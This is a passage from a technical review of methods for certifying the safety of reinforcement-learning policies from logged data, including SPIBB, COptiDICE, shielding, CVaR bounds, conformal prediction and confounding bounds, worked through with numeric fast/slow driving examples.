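| No-worse conditions, no budget | 91.62 | 15.18 | 13.56 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, ε = 0.01 (chosen setting) | 66.11 | 13.42 | 13.46 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB, ε = 0.1 | 73.70 | 12.30 | 13.80 |
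| Importance-sampling alternative | 65.95 | 13.37 | 13.37 |

The chosen setting gives a small improvement on both measures. At ε = 0.1, the policy satisfies the cost condition under one estimator but violates it under the other. A score of 97.68 would mean that nearly every patient survived, so it is more likely an estimation error than a real effect. Satija and colleagues warn against reading these results as evidence that the policies are ready for use.

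The alternative's score of 65.95 is the same on all ten random splits of the data, and it equals a score the paper gives elsewhere for the clinicians. The alternative probably just returned the clinicians' policy, evaluated on a single split.

When survival and common treatments were weighted equally, Multi-Objective SPIBB reached a survival score of 86.77 and a rare-treatment cost of 2.53. The results were identical with no budget, and optimizing the weighted sum without safety conditions did about as well, so these scores provide little evidence of how well the safety method works.

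Neither method was run in a way that preserved its stated guarantee. Satija and colleagues set δ to 1 for Multi-Objective SPIBB in the sepsis experiment and tuned only ε. The alternative method mixes a proposed policy with the baseline in ten proportions and returns the best mixture that passes a test. It tests all ten mixtures on the same data with an approximate t-test, without dividing δ among them. It also compares them with the baseline's average score without accounting for the error in that average.

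### COptiDICE: an upper cost estimate inside the search

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, aim for the absolute limit from the start. Their algorithm searches over occupancy ratios to maximize estimated reward, with a penalty for moving far from the logged data, while keeping an upper estimate of cost below the limit. To get the upper estimate, it reweights the logged steps within an allowed divergence, as CoinDICE does, but keeps the occupancy ratio fixed instead of recomputing it for every reweighting. The calculation then takes little enough compute to repeat throughout the search.

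In tests on 10,000 random environments with a cost limit of 0.1, staying close to a baseline was not enough to meet the limit reliably. A cost-limited version of SPIBB did fairly well when the logging policy had a cost of 0.09. When the logging policy had a cost of 0.11, that version and every other comparison method exceeded the limit because they stayed close to a policy that already exceeded it. COptiDICE was the only method that generally met the limit, and it did so only when it used the upper cost estimate instead of a plain one.

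The upper estimate still does not certify that the policy respects the cost limit. The user chooses the allowed divergence, which in these tests was 0.1 divided by the number of episodes. For episodes with one decision, this adds only about 0.45 standard errors, which corresponds to 67% confidence. In the fast/slow example with 2,000 decisions, the upper estimate is 0.114, compared with 0.124 from CoinDICE at 95%. The search also tends to find policies whose cost is underestimated from the log, and the algorithm does not test them separately afterward. For continuous actions, the algorithm also trains a network to imitate the solution, and the network may behave differently.

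Lee and colleagues report average cost over the runs. The average can be below 0.1 even when many individual policies are above it, whereas a certificate limits how often that happens. An analyst could use COptiDICE to propose a candidate policy and then apply a safety test to data not used in the search.

### Shielding from logged data

A shield removes actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Shields normally require a known model of the environment, but Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from logged data. They point out that SPIBB does not guarantee safety and relies on the baseline being safe.

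Their method puts an interval around the probability of every possible transition between states. For each action, it then finds the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold θ. The method removes blocked actions from the baseline, divides their probability equally among the allowed ones, and runs SPIBB with this modified baseline. Otherwise, SPIBB would copy a dangerous action from the original baseline whenever the log contained too few examples of it.

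With high probability, the agent could then still keep its risk below θ from that point on after any allowed action, but the policy might not do so. Suppose an episode has ten decisions, going fast causes a crash with probability 0.1 each time, and going slow is perfectly safe. With θ = 0.2, the shield can allow going fast at every decision, because the agent could always go slow afterwards. A policy that goes fast all ten times would crash in 65% of episodes. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable. As a result, the shield doesn't enforce a limit on a policy's total cost.

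The analyst must also know which states are unsafe and which moves are possible, and every state must have at least one action that meets the threshold. Where none does, the method allows the actions closest to it and the guarantee no longer holds. This could easily happen with small logs. In one benchmark with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each action, trying an action 100 times in a state leaves each probability uncertain by about 0.22, which is more than the θ of 0.2. The stated confidence is also not exact, because the intervals are centred on estimates that include a prior, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to plain frequencies.

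Over 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks, shielding generally improved both average and worst-case reward when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a higher average reward than the unshielded runs as a whole, at every log size. But Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by whether a policy's reward is negative, so these results don't show how often episodes were unsafe.

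## Limits on tail risk and on single episodes

The guarantees so far limit the mean cost of an episode. Suppose one policy costs exactly 10 in every episode, and another costs 0 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the remaining 1%. Both have a mean cost of 10, so they either both meet a limit on the mean or both violate it. If a cost of 1,000 would be a disaster, the limit must be on something other than the mean.

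### Quantiles and tail averages

Let F(x) be the probability that an episode costs at most x. The quantile at level α is the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ α, and when the quantity is a cost, its usual name is value at risk (VaR). Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean cost of the worst 1 − α share of episodes. If no episode can cost more than M,

CVaR_α = (1 / (1 − α)) × ∫₀ᴹ min(1 − F(x), 1 − α) dx.

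| Measure | Always 10 | 1,000 once in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| VaR, 95% | 10 | 0 |
| VaR, 99.5% | 10 | 1,000 |
| CVaR, 95% | 10 | 200 |
| CVaR, 99% | 10 | 1,000 |

At the 95% level, VaR makes the dangerous policy look better, because the 1% of its episodes that cost 1,000 lie beyond that quantile. CVaR includes them because it averages the worst 5% of episodes. For this policy, those are the 1% that cost 1,000 and another 4% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 200.

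Most of this literature concerns returns, for which the lower tail is the bad one. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) defines CVaR as the average of the lowest returns. Applied unchanged to costs, that formula averages the lowest-cost episodes and gives the dangerous policy a risk of zero. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes CVaR in its introduction as an average over the lower tail, but its formula averages the upper tail, which is what a cost limit needs.

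### Bounding the whole distribution

Ordinary importance weighting corrects the mean. Chandak and colleagues correct the whole distribution by weighting an indicator instead of the cost:

F̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × 1{cᵢ ≤ x},

where the indicator is 1 if episode i cost at most x and 0 otherwise. For each x this is an importance-weighted estimate of a mean, so it is unbiased for the same reason as before. It can exceed 1 in a particular log. Because it uses product weights, it doesn't need the Markov property.

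Their method, Universal Off-Policy Evaluation, then computes bounds as follows:

1. Choose a number of costs x₁ < x₂ < … < x_K, called key points.
2. Bound F at each key point with a concentration inequality, dividing δ among the points.
3. Join the bounds into a band. F never decreases, so a lower bound at one key point also holds at every higher cost.
4. Among all distributions inside the band, find the one with the worst value of the chosen risk measure.

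The worst cost distribution in the band is its lower edge, which puts as much probability as possible on high costs. Substituting that edge for F in the formula above gives an upper bound on CVaR.

Using a lower bound on F(x) avoids the direction problem described earlier, because F(x) is the mean of a non-negative weighted quantity. Like bounding the shortfall, this needs far more data when harms are rare.

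Suppose M = 1,000 and the policy always costs 10. If the analyst has shown only that F(10) ≥ 0.99, the remaining 1% of episodes might cost 1,000, so the bound on 95% CVaR is 208. To get the bound below 50, the analyst must show that F(10) is at least about 0.998. Running the policy itself for 1,500 episodes would be enough, since none would cost more than 10. With a log of single decisions and the weights from the fast/slow example, even the normal approximation needs about 166,000 episodes, because the analyst must show that the weights average 1 to within 0.2%.

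A single band gives bounds on the mean, the variance, every quantile and CVaR, and all of these bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The analyst can therefore choose which measure to report after seeing the band, but has to choose which policy to test before seeing it.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a gridworld in which the agent saw only part of the state. Over 30 trials with δ = 0.05, the bounds on the mean were competitive with the truncation bound of Thomas and colleagues, which is designed only for the mean. The bounds on the variance often needed a tenth as much data as a specialized method. Bounds on CVaR and variance narrowed more slowly than bounds on the median because they depend on the tail, which is rarely observed. A bootstrap version was much tighter but has no exact guarantee. When users' interests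 in the recommender system changed over time, a band that assumed stable interests missed the true future distribution.

### How much harder the tail is to estimate

The 2021 paper by Huang and colleagues covers single decisions and gives a general rule for converting an error in F into an error in a risk measure. If the estimate of F is wrong by at most e at every cost, the mean is wrong by at most M × e, and CVaR by at most M × e / (1 − α). With M = 1,000, an error of 0.01 in F can change the mean by 10 and the 95% CVaR by 200. (The paper prints the CVaR factor as 1/α in one remark, which doesn't match its own formula.)

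No such rule exists for VaR. If a policy costs 1,000 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, its 99% VaR is 0, but if the probability rises to 1.01%, its VaR is 1,000. Huang and colleagues leave VaR out for this reason. The lowest cost at which the band's lower edge reaches α still bounds VaR, but this bound may jump when the log changes slightly.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, ask how well any method could do. They state that in a large enough log, whatever estimator the analyst uses, some cost distribution leads to an expected error in CVaR of at least a constant times

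(M / (1 − α)) × √(E[w²] / n).

The factor 1/(1 − α) can't hold for every level with the same constant, because as α approaches 1 it would imply an error greater than M, which is impossible. At a fixed level, the dependence on the weights is what matters. In the fast/slow example, the mean squared weight after 50 decisions is 70,000, so in the worst case the analyst needs on the order of 70,000 times as many episodes as a direct trial.

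Occupancy ratios can avoid this growth for the mean when different histories lead to the same state. They can't by themselves determine a tail, because they don't record which costs fall in the same episode. Suppose each episode has ten decisions. In one environment, a single coin flip at the start decides whether all ten cost 1 or all ten cost 0. In another, a separate flip decides each cost. In both, each decision costs 1 half the time, and the mean total is 5. The worst 5% of episodes average a total of 10 in the first environment and about 8.2 in the second. Huang and colleagues leave open whether occupancy-based methods can be extended to tail risk.

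They instead offer a doubly robust estimate, which uses a fitted model to predict the full distribution of the remaining return from each state. On a cliff-walking task and a diabetes simulator, both with 200 decisions per episode, this estimated the mean and CVaR more accurately than weighting alone, although the model alone could do better with very little data. But the proved error bound contains the largest single-decision ratio raised to the power H. With a ratio of 2 and 200 decisions, that factor is about 10⁶⁰, so the method can estimate the mean and CVaR but can't certify a limit on them.

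They also compare weighting the episodes at or below x with weighting those above it. In cliff walking, weighting the episodes above x gave far more accurate estimates of the mean and CVaR of cost. This is the same choice as the one between weighted cost and weighted shortfall, and it carries the same danger when a log contains no harm.

### Predicting the next episode's cost

Conformal prediction gives an interval for the cost of the next episode, whereas a bound on CVaR or VaR describes the policy. It assumes the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Suppose 99 episodes have been run under a policy and a hundredth is about to start. The new cost is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so with probability at least 95% it is no higher than the 95th smallest of the first 99. The same reasoning works for any cost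 distribution and any sample size.

Logged episodes from another policy aren't exchangeable with the next one. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, restore the argument with weights for problems with a single decision. They set aside part of the log for calibration and give each calibration outcome a score for how badly it fits a model's prediction. They then weight the scores:

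pᵢ = wᵢ / (Σⱼ wⱼ + w), with a share of w / (Σⱼ wⱼ + w) left for the next episode,

where w is the weight the next episode would have if it cost y. Since the next score is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The interval contains every y whose score is no higher than the 95% quantile of these weighted scores.

The weight here is the outcome's probability given the context under the target policy, divided by the same probability under the behavior policy. In the fast/slow example, it is 0.11 / 0.08 = 1.375 for a collision and 0.89 / 0.92 ≈ 0.97 for a safe decision. The analyst must estimate these ratios even if the log records every action probability, because they also depend on how often each action leads to each outcome.

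If ŵ is the estimated weight, the guaranteed probability drops from 95% to 95% − Δ_w, where

Δ_w = ½ × E|ŵ − w|

over episodes from the behavior policy. Suppose the log gives the old policy's probability of going fast as 0.2 when it was really 0.1, and the collision rates are accurate. Then Δ_w is about 0.018, and the guarantee falls to about 93.2%. An analyst can't compute this loss, since it depends on the true weights.

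In return, the interval can adapt to the context, so it is wider for patients whose outcomes are harder to predict. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, points out that the distribution bounds above give everyone the same interval, which can be too wide to be informative.

*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) avoids estimating the outcome ratio by subsampling the log. It assumes that the log records every factor that influenced both action and outcome, and that the logging policy gave every action at least some fixed positive probability in every context, including actions the target policy never takes.

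### What a 95% prediction interval does not promise

Like the CP-Gen intervals described earlier, these intervals don't bound the mean cost. For the policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 once in a hundred episodes, the 95% upper prediction limit is almost always 0, and would be even if that rare cost were a million.

The guarantee also averages over patients. If 5% of patients have kidney disease, intervals that miss the outcome for all of them but contain it for everyone else still have 95% coverage. Taufiq and colleagues note that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each context without further assumptions. Their result for individual contexts holds only in the limit of large samples and requires consistent estimates of the target policy's quantiles, which they call a strong assumption.

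Finally, the 95% guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With 99 calibration episodes from the policy itself and continuous costs, 44% of calibration sets give a limit that the next episode has more than a 5% chance of exceeding. For about one set in 40, that chance is more than 10%. An analyst has only one calibration set and can't tell whether it is one of these.

*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) addresses this last problem. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the log, its interval will contain the next outcome with probability at least 1 − ε. The method keeps each logged decision with probability w/B, where w is the decision's action weight and B is the largest action weight. The kept decisions are an independent sample from the target policy. In the fast/slow example with 1,000 logged decisions, the method keeps all 200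 fast decisions and about 300 of the 800 slow ones, so about 40% of the kept decisions are fast, matching the new policy.

The method then chooses a stricter cut-off. With 100 calibration outcomes and ε = δ = 0.05, it uses the 99th smallest score, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would use the 96th. With fewer than 59 outcomes, the interval is infinitely wide. If the score is the cost, the result is an upper confidence bound on the 95% VaR, so it can support a certificate in this report's sense. But the method keeps only about n/B decisions, where B is the largest weight. Over 50 fast/slow decisions, B is 1.1 × 10¹⁵, so in long episodes the method would keep nothing.

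### Prediction intervals for longer episodes

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, extend weighted conformal prediction to episodes with several decisions. They show that the outcome ratio equals the average product weight among logged episodes with the same starting state and total reward, and they estimate that average. They calibrate the interval on the totals of single episodes, so its guarantee applies to the next episode's total. They call it an interval for the policy's value, although that term normally means the expected total.

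The loss Δ_w also applies here and can be much larger. Foffano and colleagues tested their method on managing a stock of up to ten items, with a logging policy that chose a random order 40% of the time. When the target policy chose a random order 15% of the time, the product weight over 20 decisions could reach about 450. By their formula, guaranteeing a loss of at most five percentage points would then take more than 30 million logged episodes for every combination of starting state and total.

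The intervals did better in practice than this bound requires. The tests aimed for 90% coverage on episodes of 20 or 40 decisions. At 20 decisions, the version based on Taufiq and colleagues kept its coverage but gave wide intervals, because its score centres every interval on the old policy's results. Foffano and colleagues treat the two ends of the interval separately, or use the total itself as the score, which lets the interval move towards the new policy's results. These versions gave shorter intervals with better coverage. A bootstrap of weighted quantiles, which has no coverage guarantee, deteriorated quickly at 40 decisions unless the two policies were nearly the same.

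When a process never ends, nobody can observe its full return. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds a substitute by adding the first k observed rewards to a return drawn from a learned distribution and discounted by γᵏ. The weight then includes only k ratios, however long the process runs. The method samples calibration segments in proportion to their weights and computes an interval. It repeats this many times and keeps the values that enough of the intervals contain.

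The guarantee holds only as the sample size grows to infinity, and the coverage it guarantees is lower than the target by two error terms. The first is the error in the estimated weights, which tends to grow with k. The second comes from the learned distribution and shrinks in proportion to the square root of γᵏ. The theorem also assumes that returns have a bounded density, so it does not cover costs that are exactly zero in most episodes, as collision costs usually are.

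Gan and colleagues tried k from 1 to 5 in two simulated environments with γ = 0.8. Their intervals had coverage near the intended 90% but widened as k grew. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution contained the return too seldom. The two policies were similar in these tests. In one test, the probability of leaving a state changed only from 0.4 to 0.5. With γ = 0.8 and k = 5, the learned part accounts for about a third of the total discount weight, but with γ = 0.99 it would account for 95%. A safety problem with little or no discounting would therefore rely almost entirely on the model unless k were large, and a large k would bring back the product weights.

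### Adjusting a policy instead of accepting or refusing it

The methods above evaluate a fixed policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use conformal calibration to choose one. They start from a policy π₀ that is known to respect the limit and an optimized policy π that nobody has tested, and combine them by capping the ratio between the two:

π_β(a|s) ∝ min(π(a|s), β × π₀(a|s)).

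A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the optimized one. The method raises β step by step. At each step it computes the weighted average cost of the logged decisions, plus one imaginary decision with the maximum cost and the largest possible weight. It stops before this average exceeds the limit. It can act by drawing from one of the two policies and rejecting some draws, without retraining the optimized policy.

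In the fast/slow example, if the safe policy goes fast with probability 0.2 and the optimized one with probability 0.95, then β = 0.5 gives capped values of 0.1 for fast and 0.05 for slow. The combined policy therefore goes fast two thirds of the time and has a cost of exactly 0.15. With a typical log of 2,000 decisions, the method would stop just short of that, with a 0.66 probability of going fast and a true cost of 0.149.

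A Seldonian test on the same log was far more conservative. Fixed-sequence testing with the empirical Bernstein bound ended at a probability of 0.42, because the two methods guarantee different things. The Seldonian test caps at 5% the probability of approving a policy that exceeds the cost limit. Conformal Policy Control limits the expected cost, averaged over the logs that the analyst might have received. By the normal approximation, it would deploy a policy with a true cost above 0.15 in a little under half of those logs, though the excess would usually be small. That may be acceptable to someone who makes many such deployments and cares about their overall harm, but it is weak assurance about a single deployment.

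The limit on expected cost isn't exact either. With B as the largest possible cost, the theorem gives

expected cost ≤ d + max(d, B − d) × ε,

where ε is the expected relative change in β when one calibration point is replaced by another. With a limit of 0.15 and a maximum cost of 1, an ε of 0.02 would add 0.017 to the limit. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These are too expensive to compute when the data come from several rounds of earlier policies, so Prinster and colleagues approximate those policies by a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples.

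Conformal Policy Control distinguishes its method, which can regulate a policy that someone else trained so that it is safe enough to use, from Seldonian algorithms, which certify the policy they return. High Confidence Policy Improvement can also mix an outside policy with the old one and test the mixture, so the two approaches differ less than this distinction suggests. A more important difference is that Conformal Policy Control depends on π₀ being safe, whereas a Seldonian test can reject a bad candidate without that assumption.

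The method can address single episodes if the user redefines the cost as 1 when an episode's total cost exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. The limit then applies to how often episodes exceed the threshold, provided the policies' probabilities refer to whole episodes.

Prinster and colleagues tested a related procedure that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. It kept the average share of false claims at or below the chosen level and retained at least as many true claims as Learn-then-Test, which is more conservative because it provides a high-probability guarantee. They tested policy control itself on choosing training data for three regression problems. The rate of constraint violations stayed at the intended 20%, and in some cases the controlled policy led to more accurate predictions than the uncontrolled one.

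In a third experiment, a small language model generated sequences for a synthetic task modeled on biomolecular design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. Policy control kept that share near the chosen level and slightly improved the designs when the level was above 60%. A laboratory can discard most of the sequences it generates, but a limit above 60% would be useless in a medical setting where each violation injured a patient.

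## Unknown, deterministic and confounded logging policies

Every importance-weighted guarantee so far, whether on a mean, a tail or a single episode, requires dividing by the probability that the old policy gave to each logged action. Software that chooses at random can record this probability as it acts, but doctors and drivers can't, so the analyst has to estimate it. Estimation often works well, but not if the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions, or if it reacted to something missing from the log.

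### Estimating the probabilities from the log

The simplest estimate of an action's probability under the logging policy is the share of logged decisions in a given state that took the action. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using estimated probabilities often lowers the evaluation error, even when the analyst knows the true ones.

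In the earlier log, the old policy happened to go fast 240 times in 1,000 instead of 200, with 48 fast collisions and 38 slow ones. Using the true probability of 0.2 gave an estimate of 0.1245, and self-normalizing reduced it to 0.119. Using the observed frequency of 0.24 instead makes the weights 0.4 / 0.24 for fast decisions and 0.6 / 0.76 for slow ones. The estimate is then (80 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.11, which is exactly right, because dividing by the frequency in the actual log removes the chance excess of fast decisions.

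*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a single decision this is the same as a doubly robust estimate whose cost model is the average logged cost of each action. In the fast/slow example, the variance per decision falls from 0.170 to 0.149 in large logs, the same drop as with an accurate cost model.

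The gain depends on estimating the probabilities from the same data that they are used to weight. When Hanna and colleagues estimated them from a separate log in a gridworld experiment, the error was higher than with the true probabilities. A separate log has its own chance imbalances, which don't match those in the data being weighted.

Using the same data, however, rules out the exact bounds described earlier, because each weight now depends on all the other decisions in the log and the estimate is slightly wrong on average. Suppose a state occurs ten times in the log. With probability 11%, none of those ten decisions is fast, and the estimate then leaves out the fast part of the new policy's cost. The estimate therefore averages 0.101 instead of 0.11, which is unsafe because it understates the cost.

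Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. If the estimated probabilities depend on more of the episode's history, ordinary importance weighting has lower variance in large logs but higher bias in small ones. The variance falls even if the old policy ignored that history. With occupancy ratios, using more history raises the variance as well.

Neural networks add the risk of overfitting. When Hanna and colleagues trained a network to imitate the old policy of a simulated hopping robot, the estimated value was too high early in training and too low by the end. As the network fitted the logged actions more closely, it gave them higher probabilities, which made the importance weights smaller. If the estimated value were a cost, an overfitted network would make the new policy look safer than it is.

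Using frequencies also weakens the check that the average weight is close to 1. With true probabilities, an average far from 1 is a warning. But frequencies make the average exactly 1 in any state where the log contains every action the new policy might take, so the average there cannot show whether the probabilities are right.

An analyst can recover an exact bound by estimating the probabilities on separate data and allowing for the error in those estimates. Suppose the separate data contain 1,000 decisions, 200 of them fast. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of going fast is between 0.153 and 0.247, with 97.5% confidence. Using the lowest plausible probability for each action raises the estimated cost from 0.11 to 0.136, before adding any margin for uncertainty in the cost data. In longer episodes this correction soon makes the bound too loose to be useful, because it increases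 the weight of ten fast decisions in a row 14-fold.

### Small errors multiply

A model of the old policy is calibrated if the actions to which it gives a probability of 20% do occur 20% of the time. Poor calibration does little damage over one decision, but the weight of an episode multiplies the errors together. If each probability is off by a factor of 1.5, the weight over ten decisions can be off by a factor of up to

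1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

Suppose the old policy goes fast with probability 0.6, the fitted model estimates that probability as 0.9, and the new policy always goes fast. An episode of ten fast decisions should have a weight of 165, but the model gives it 2.9. If the new policy's true cost is 0.20, the cost estimate converges to 0.0035. If the model's estimate is 0.4 instead, the cost estimate converges to 11.5, which would block the policy but not endanger anyone. When the new policy mixes its actions, the errors partly cancel, because overstating the probability of going fast means understating the probability of going slow. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves an upper bound on the bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and gives an example in which the bias grows that fast.

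Calibration over the whole log isn't enough either. Suppose dry and icy roads are equally common, and the old policy goes fast 30% of the time on dry roads and 10% of the time on ice. A model that always predicts 20% is calibrated overall but wrong on both kinds of road. If the log records the ice, the analyst can find the error by checking calibration on each kind of road separately.

### Actions the log never contains

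A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. If a hospital gives a drug exactly when a reading passes a threshold, no number of records will show how the drug affects patients below the threshold. Similarly, if a policy chooses at random but never takes a particular action, its records can't show what that action does.

Importance weighting assigns zero cost to actions that never appear in the log. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows how this can mislead a policy search. In its example, a good policy has a cost of 0.1, and a bad one has a cost of 0.7 but takes unlogged actions 60% of the time. Even with unlimited data, a search may return the bad policy, because importance weighting counts only 0.1 of its 0.7 cost.

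The simplest remedy is to charge every unseen action the maximum cost, as bounding the shortfall does automatically. Suppose a tenth of all decisions happen in fog, where the old policy always goes slow and the new one goes fast half the time. Of the new policy's decisions, 30% are fast in clear weather, 65% are slow, and 5% are fast in fog, which the log never shows. With the usual collision rates, the decisions that the log does cover contribute

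0.30 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.0925.

This is where the ordinary estimate settles. The true cost could be anything from 0.0925, if going fast in fog never causes a collision, to

0.0925 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.1425,

if it always does. Even the higher figure is below the limit of 0.15, so a certificate is possible without knowing anything about speed in fog. But the charge leaves only 0.0075 for sampling error, and by the normal approximation the policy would need about 5,200 logged decisions to pass.

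Assigning the maximum cost to unseen actions works here because the limit is a fairly large fraction of that maximum. If the limit were one collision in 10,000 decisions, the new policy could take unseen actions at most 0.01% of the time. The added cost also grows quickly in long episodes. If each of 50 decisions has a 5% chance of being an unseen action, 92% of episodes contain at least one, and the analyst may not know which states follow it. In the worst case, the analyst has to assign the maximum cost to the rest of the episode too.

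An analyst can estimate how often the new policy takes unseen actions without knowing which actions they are. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight plus the probability of an unseen action equals 1. In the fog example, the average weight converges to 0.95 if the recorded probabilities are correct.

A doubly robust estimate fills the gap with the cost model's prediction. If the model predicts the same cost with or without fog, this adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, for a total of 0.1025. No logged outcome can correct that prediction, so the estimate's accuracy for unseen actions depends entirely on the model.

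Alternatively, the analyst can change the new policy. If it goes slow in fog, as the old one did, its cost is 0.095 and the log covers all its actions. The certificate applies only to this restricted policy, so whoever runs it must check at every decision which actions the old policy could have taken. If the old policy was deterministic in every state, this restriction makes the new policy identical to the old one.

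In experiments on image classification and credit-card fraud data, Sachdeva and colleagues found that such strict restriction produced poor policies, and they preferred to cap the total probability of unseen actions. This is sensible for learning a policy with high reward, but a cap of 5% leaves up to 5% of the maximum cost unaccounted for, which a certificate would have to add back.

### Assuming that similar situations have similar costs

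A middle course is to assume that an action's expected cost changes only gradually from one situation to the next. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. If the log lacks an action in one situation, each situation where the log has it gives an upper limit on the missing cost, equal to the estimated cost there plus L times the distance between the two situations. The lowest of these limits applies.

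Suppose visibility runs from 0 to 1, and each foggy decision is 0.2 away from the nearest logged fast decision, where the collision rate was 0.2. With L = 1, the collision rate of going fast in fog is at most 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. The charge falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the upper limit on the policy's cost falls from 0.1425 to 0.1125. With L = 4, the assumption doesn't improve on the maximum charge. The assumption also can't help with an action the old policy never took anywhere.

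Khan and colleagues tested this on one hour of news recommendations from Yahoo's front page. They simulated a logging policy that never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, then evaluated policies that would show those articles to more people. A fitted model alone overestimated the click rates. Assuming smoothness with L = 1 gave ranges 74% to 92% narrower than assuming only that a click rate lies between 0 and 1.

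The data can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough. In a test on yeast data, L = 1 and L = 2 conflicted with the observed outcomes once the sample was large. But a collision rate could rise gently in light fog and jump in dense fog, and a log with no fast decisions in fog would not show the jump. Khan and colleagues recommend asking how smooth the outcomes would have to be for the policy to qualify, and then judging whether that is plausible. In the fog example, the formula keeps the cost below 0.15 for any L up to 4.75. The cost also stays below 0.15 for any larger L, because no collision rate can exceed 1.

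The guarantee holds only in large samples, and the ranges converge too slowly for standard confidence intervals. Assigning the maximum cost avoids both problems, and an exact bound can include that cost.

### When a hidden factor influenced the actions

A confounder is something missing from the log that influenced both the action and its outcome. Return to the roads that are dry half the time and icy half the time, but suppose the log doesn't record ice:

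| Road | Old policy goes fast | Collision rate, fast | Collision rate, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Icy | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| What the log shows | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Three quarters of the logged fast decisions were made on dry roads, so their logged collision rate is (3 × 0.05 + 0.65) / 4 = 0.20. Every figure in the bottom row correctly describes the log and matches the original fast/slow example. The average weight is 1, the effective sample size is 800 per 1,000 decisions, and the estimated cost of going fast 40% of the time is again 0.11.

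But the new policy doesn't know about the ice either, so half of its fast decisions would take place on ice. Its collision rate when going fast is (0.05 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.35, and its true cost is

0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.17,

which is over the limit. A longer log only makes a wrong approval more likely. Adding a cost model doesn't help, because the model learns the same misleading rate of 0.20.

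### Why recorded probabilities protect against this

Now suppose that a computer chose the speed using a road sensor and recorded its probability of choosing fast each time, 0.3 or 0.1, but not the sensor reading. Fast decisions then have a weight of 1.33 or 4, and slow ones 0.86 or 0.67. With these weights, the estimate converges to the true cost, 0.17, even without the sensor readings.

The environment's part cancels out of the importance weight even if it was not recorded, so the weight needs only the old policy's actual probability of choosing the action. An estimate from the log can only give the average of that probability over dry and icy roads, 0.2, which is wrong for both.

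Chandak and colleagues prove that their estimate of the whole cost distribution has the same protection if the log has support. Methods that rely on the Markov property lack this protection, as the brake example showed. Bruns-Smith (2022) points out in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* that a lasting hidden state biases many of these methods even in a randomized trial.

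### Bounding the effect of a confounder

If nobody recorded the probabilities, the analyst can ask how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn the certificate. Under the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, the odds of each action given the hidden confounder differ from the average odds by at most a factor of Γ, so Γ = 1 means no confounding.

Take an action with average probability p. Under this limit, the weight that an outcome should have received can exceed the weight it did receive by a factor of at most p + (1 − p)Γ. In the worst case, this largest factor applies to every collision, and safe outcomes get less weight so that the average stays the same. For Γ = 2.25, the factor is 2 for fast decisions and 1.25 for slow ones, so the collision rates could be as high as 0.40 and 0.0625. The table gives the resulting limits on the new policy's cost, assuming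 an endless log:

| Γ | Old policy's possible probability of going fast | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1.25 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.128 |
| 1.57 | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.150 |
| 2.25 | 0.10 to 0.36 | 0.198 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.48 |

The certificate therefore holds for any confounder with Γ up to 1.57. The ice corresponds to Γ = 2.25, and the bound for that value contains the true cost of 0.17. The last row gives the bound without any assumption about the confounder. Of all decisions, 4% were fast and ended in a collision, and the 80% that were slow might all have ended in one at high speed, so the collision rate of going fast could be as high as 0.84. Taufiq derives bounds for sequences of decisions that also hold under any amount of confounding, but notes that such bounds can be conservative.

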